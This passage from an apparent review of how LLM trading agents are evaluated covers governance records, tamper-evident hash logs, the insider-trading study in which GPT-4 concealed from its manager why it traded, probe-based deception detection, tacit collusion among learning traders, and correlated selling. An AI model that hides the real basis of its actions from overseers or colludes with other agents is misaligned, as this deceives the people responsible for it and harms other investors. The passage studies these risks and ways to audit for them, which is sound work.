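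An agent that followed a fixed sequence of steps coped better with false news. It earned 5.8% in the month, with a maximum drawdown of 1% and a Sharpe ratio of 6.76. But Yan and colleagues point out that false stories still drove its decisions, and that the fixed process only kept its positions small. The test covered one month and left out trading costs, so it shows how such failures happen but not how often.

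Good returns can also come from a strategy that the client did not request. *Reliable Before Profitable* (Mao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agent systems turn 97 written trading rules into working programs. A program passed only if it ran, met the stated requirements and left records showing that it behaved as required. A program that fails can still produce an attractive backtest of a different strategy. The researchers' own system passed 90.7% of the tasks, and the comparison systems passed between 74% and 85%.

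### What governance records capture

Qu and Chen, whose performance comparison appeared earlier, also kept governance records of how each decision was made. These count how often the risk officer rejected a plan, how often the agent made no trade, how many proposed changes the program trimmed to fit the limits, and how many limits the final portfolio broke. Like the mandate certificate, these records concern decisions rather than profits, but unlike it, they don't require knowing the market's true probabilities.

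Comparing proposed trades with final ones can expose recklessness that the limits hide. When Qu and Chen removed the committee's news, memory and optimiser, its Sharpe ratio was no worse than the full version's. But according to the records, the stripped version did about half as much analysis and proposed the largest trades of any version. The program trimmed those trades to keep the final portfolios within the limits. A client who saw only the returns might loosen the limits without knowing that the good record depended on them.

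Xue (2026), in *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, found a similar pattern in a test with 51 US shares. The language models gave a separate reason for each company and proposed large positions in shares that tend to move together. A risk program then reduced those positions, so the resulting return measures the combined performance of the models and the program.

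Counting days without a trade was useful in a four-week test with simulated money. Working alone, Gemini 3.5 Flash left its portfolio unchanged in 9 of 18 rounds and MiniMax-M3 in 8. Judging by the returns alone, this could have looked like patience. The records showed that Gemini had analysed the market but used up its tool calls before submitting a portfolio, while MiniMax had submitted answers in an invalid format. In both cases the program kept the old holdings by default. After the researchers changed how the program handled failed answers, both models traded on all six remaining days.

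Governance records can mislead too. The single-agent version has no risk officer, so the program marks every plan as approved. Someone who read the approval field without knowing this would see a perfect compliance record.

The program makes tampering visible by computing a hash for each round, a short code that changes if anything in the record changes. Each hash also depends on the previous one, so altering an old entry breaks the chain. Qu and Chen acknowledge that someone who controlled the whole store could replace it and recompute every hash. An outside party would need to keep its own copy of the latest hash to detect that.

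### A trader with inside information

The best-known example of profitable misconduct by a trading agent comes from the 2023 paper *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure*, by Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn. They gave GPT-4 the role of a trader at a simulated company under pressure to improve its results. The agent received a tip about an unannounced merger. It knew that management disapproved of insider trading but bought the shares anyway. In its reports to its manager, it consistently hid the real reason for the trade, although nobody had told it to deceive.

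The researchers designed the scenario to make the temptation strong, and GPT-4 is now several generations old. The experiment shows that a model can behave this way without instruction, but not how often today's models would do so in ordinary work. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reused the scenario in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025) to test a detector that reads a model's internal activations instead of its text. They found that it usually distinguished deceptive reports from honest ones on a Llama model, but did not consider it reliable enough for a robust defence.

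A backtest would have counted the merger profit toward the agent's score. The trade would also have passed an execution check, because the agent did buy the shares it reported buying. To catch the misconduct, an auditor would need a record of everything the agent had read, including the tip.

### Traders that learn not to compete

The extra profit from collusion comes from harming others. Suppose two traders know that a share is worth $3 more than its current price. Every 100 shares they buy raises the price by $1, and both pay the final price.

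| Behaviour | Shares each buys | Rise in price | Profit per share | Profit each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing | 100 | $2.00 | $1.00 | $100.00 |
| Holding back | 75 | $1.50 | $1.50 | $112.50 |

When both traders hold back, each earns an eighth more. If the share's final value is uncertain, the Sharpe ratio rises by half, because the average profit per share rises by half while its standard deviation stays the same. The people who sell to the traders receive a lower price, and the market price reflects only half of what the traders know instead of two thirds.

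Holding back is hard to sustain without an agreement, because each trader can gain by buying more. If one buys 75 shares, the other earns the most, about $127, by buying 112.5.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which the informed traders were reinforcement-learning algorithms. The algorithms learned to earn more than competition would allow, "without agreement, communication, or intent". Dou and colleagues identify two ways this happens.

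One is a price-trigger strategy. Each algorithm trades cautiously until an unexpected price move suggests that another has traded aggressively, then trades aggressively itself for a while. In the example, the first algorithm to trade aggressively earns an extra $14 once, but loses $12.50 in every round of the competition that follows. The strategy works only when there is too little random trading to disguise this behavior and many investors do not respond to information.

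Under other conditions, the cause is a flaw in learning that the paper calls "over-pruning bias". A large position loses more in an unlucky trial, so an algorithm may abandon large positions after a few such trials and never learn that they are profitable on average. If all the algorithms have this flaw, they trade too little and share a higher profit. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that this form of collusion persists even in efficient markets. It would also be harder to police, because there is no threat or punishment for an investigator to find.

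In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) disputes the journalist's summary of this result, that trading bots form cartels. Brown argues that collusion means a secret agreement, while the Wharton paper itself denies any agreement or intent. That objection matters for deciding whether anyone has broken the law, but it does not reduce the loss to the other investors. A stronger reason for caution is that the evidence comes from simulations, and real markets have many more competitors.

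An ordinary backtest could not detect either form of collusion, because it contains no rivals and holding back does not improve the recorded price.

### When many agents sell together

Similar agents can also harm a market by making the same mistake at the same time. Suppose 100 agents each sell on 5% of days, and every sale lowers the price by 0.1%. If their decisions are independent, about five sell on a typical day and the price falls by 0.5%. More than 15 sell on fewer than one day in 10,000. If all 100 follow the same signal, they sell on the same 5% of days, and the price falls by 10% on each of those days.

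Each agent's backtest is the same in both cases because each agent is tested alone. Part of the loss also falls on others with no connection to the agents, such as a pension fund that has to sell that day.

*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* explains why this could matter more as agents spread. Markets can produce sensible prices even when individual traders are naive, provided their errors are independent and tend to cancel out. Agents that run on the same model or learn from similar data may make the same errors.

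Earlier results are mixed on whether trading agents would all sell at once. All ten language models in PortBench did worse than equal weight in the 2022 decline, which suggests a shared weakness. But in the NEXTFUND comparison, two models that nearly always agreed about a share usually traded it differently. Models can therefore agree about the market without selling at the same time, although thousands of copies of one model with the same prompt would be much more alike than those two.

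The classical rules have the same problem. Every fund that runs the minimum-variance rule on the same prices and settings gets the same weights and would rebalance in the same direction on the same day. The danger depends on how much money follows one method, whether or not that method involves AI.

### Should the audit come before the return?

Chen and colleagues argue in *Standard Benchmarks Fail* (2025) that researchers should judge financial agents first by their risks and then by their performance. *FinVault* (2026), a safety benchmark for financial agents, cites the paper and argues that completion rates don't reflect how unequal the costs of failure are in finance. An agent that handles 99 orders correctly and sends the hundredth to the wrong account has a 99% success rate, but that one error could cost more than the other 99 orders earned. Chen and colleagues propose stress tests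 for problems such as invented facts and manipulated instructions.

The opposing view is that this criticism faults the Sharpe ratio for not doing something it was never meant to do. Sharpe designed it to compare reward with variability, and investment firms employ compliance staff because nobody expects to judge conduct from a performance figure. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) supports part of this view. It separates benchmark results from approval for real use, and notes that an error in permissions can matter more than a fluent answer. On this view, researchers should keep the return score as it is and add other checks.

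Both sides accept that an agent needs more than a return score, but they disagree about whether to check for misconduct before or after ranking agents by return. The order matters because some kinds of misconduct raise returns. Suppose 10 of 100 agents use inside information, which raises their true annual Sharpe ratio from 0 to 1. After a one-year test, about three of the ten highest-scoring agents would be insiders, compared with an average of one in ten agents chosen at random. Ranking by return first therefore concentrates misconduct among the agents that a client is most likely to choose. An audit of the finalists could still remove the insiders, but only if it could detect concealed misconduct.

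The main argument for auditing only the finalists is cost. Liu and colleagues used two annotators to audit 1,384 trades, and two outside experts helped settle disagreements. Automation could make this cheaper, since GPT-6 Pro agreed with the final human labels about 94% of the time. But an audit of one agent's records would not reveal collusion or simultaneous selling, because every report could be accurate and every trade within its limits. Testing for those harms requires a simulated market in which several agents trade at once and their orders move the price.
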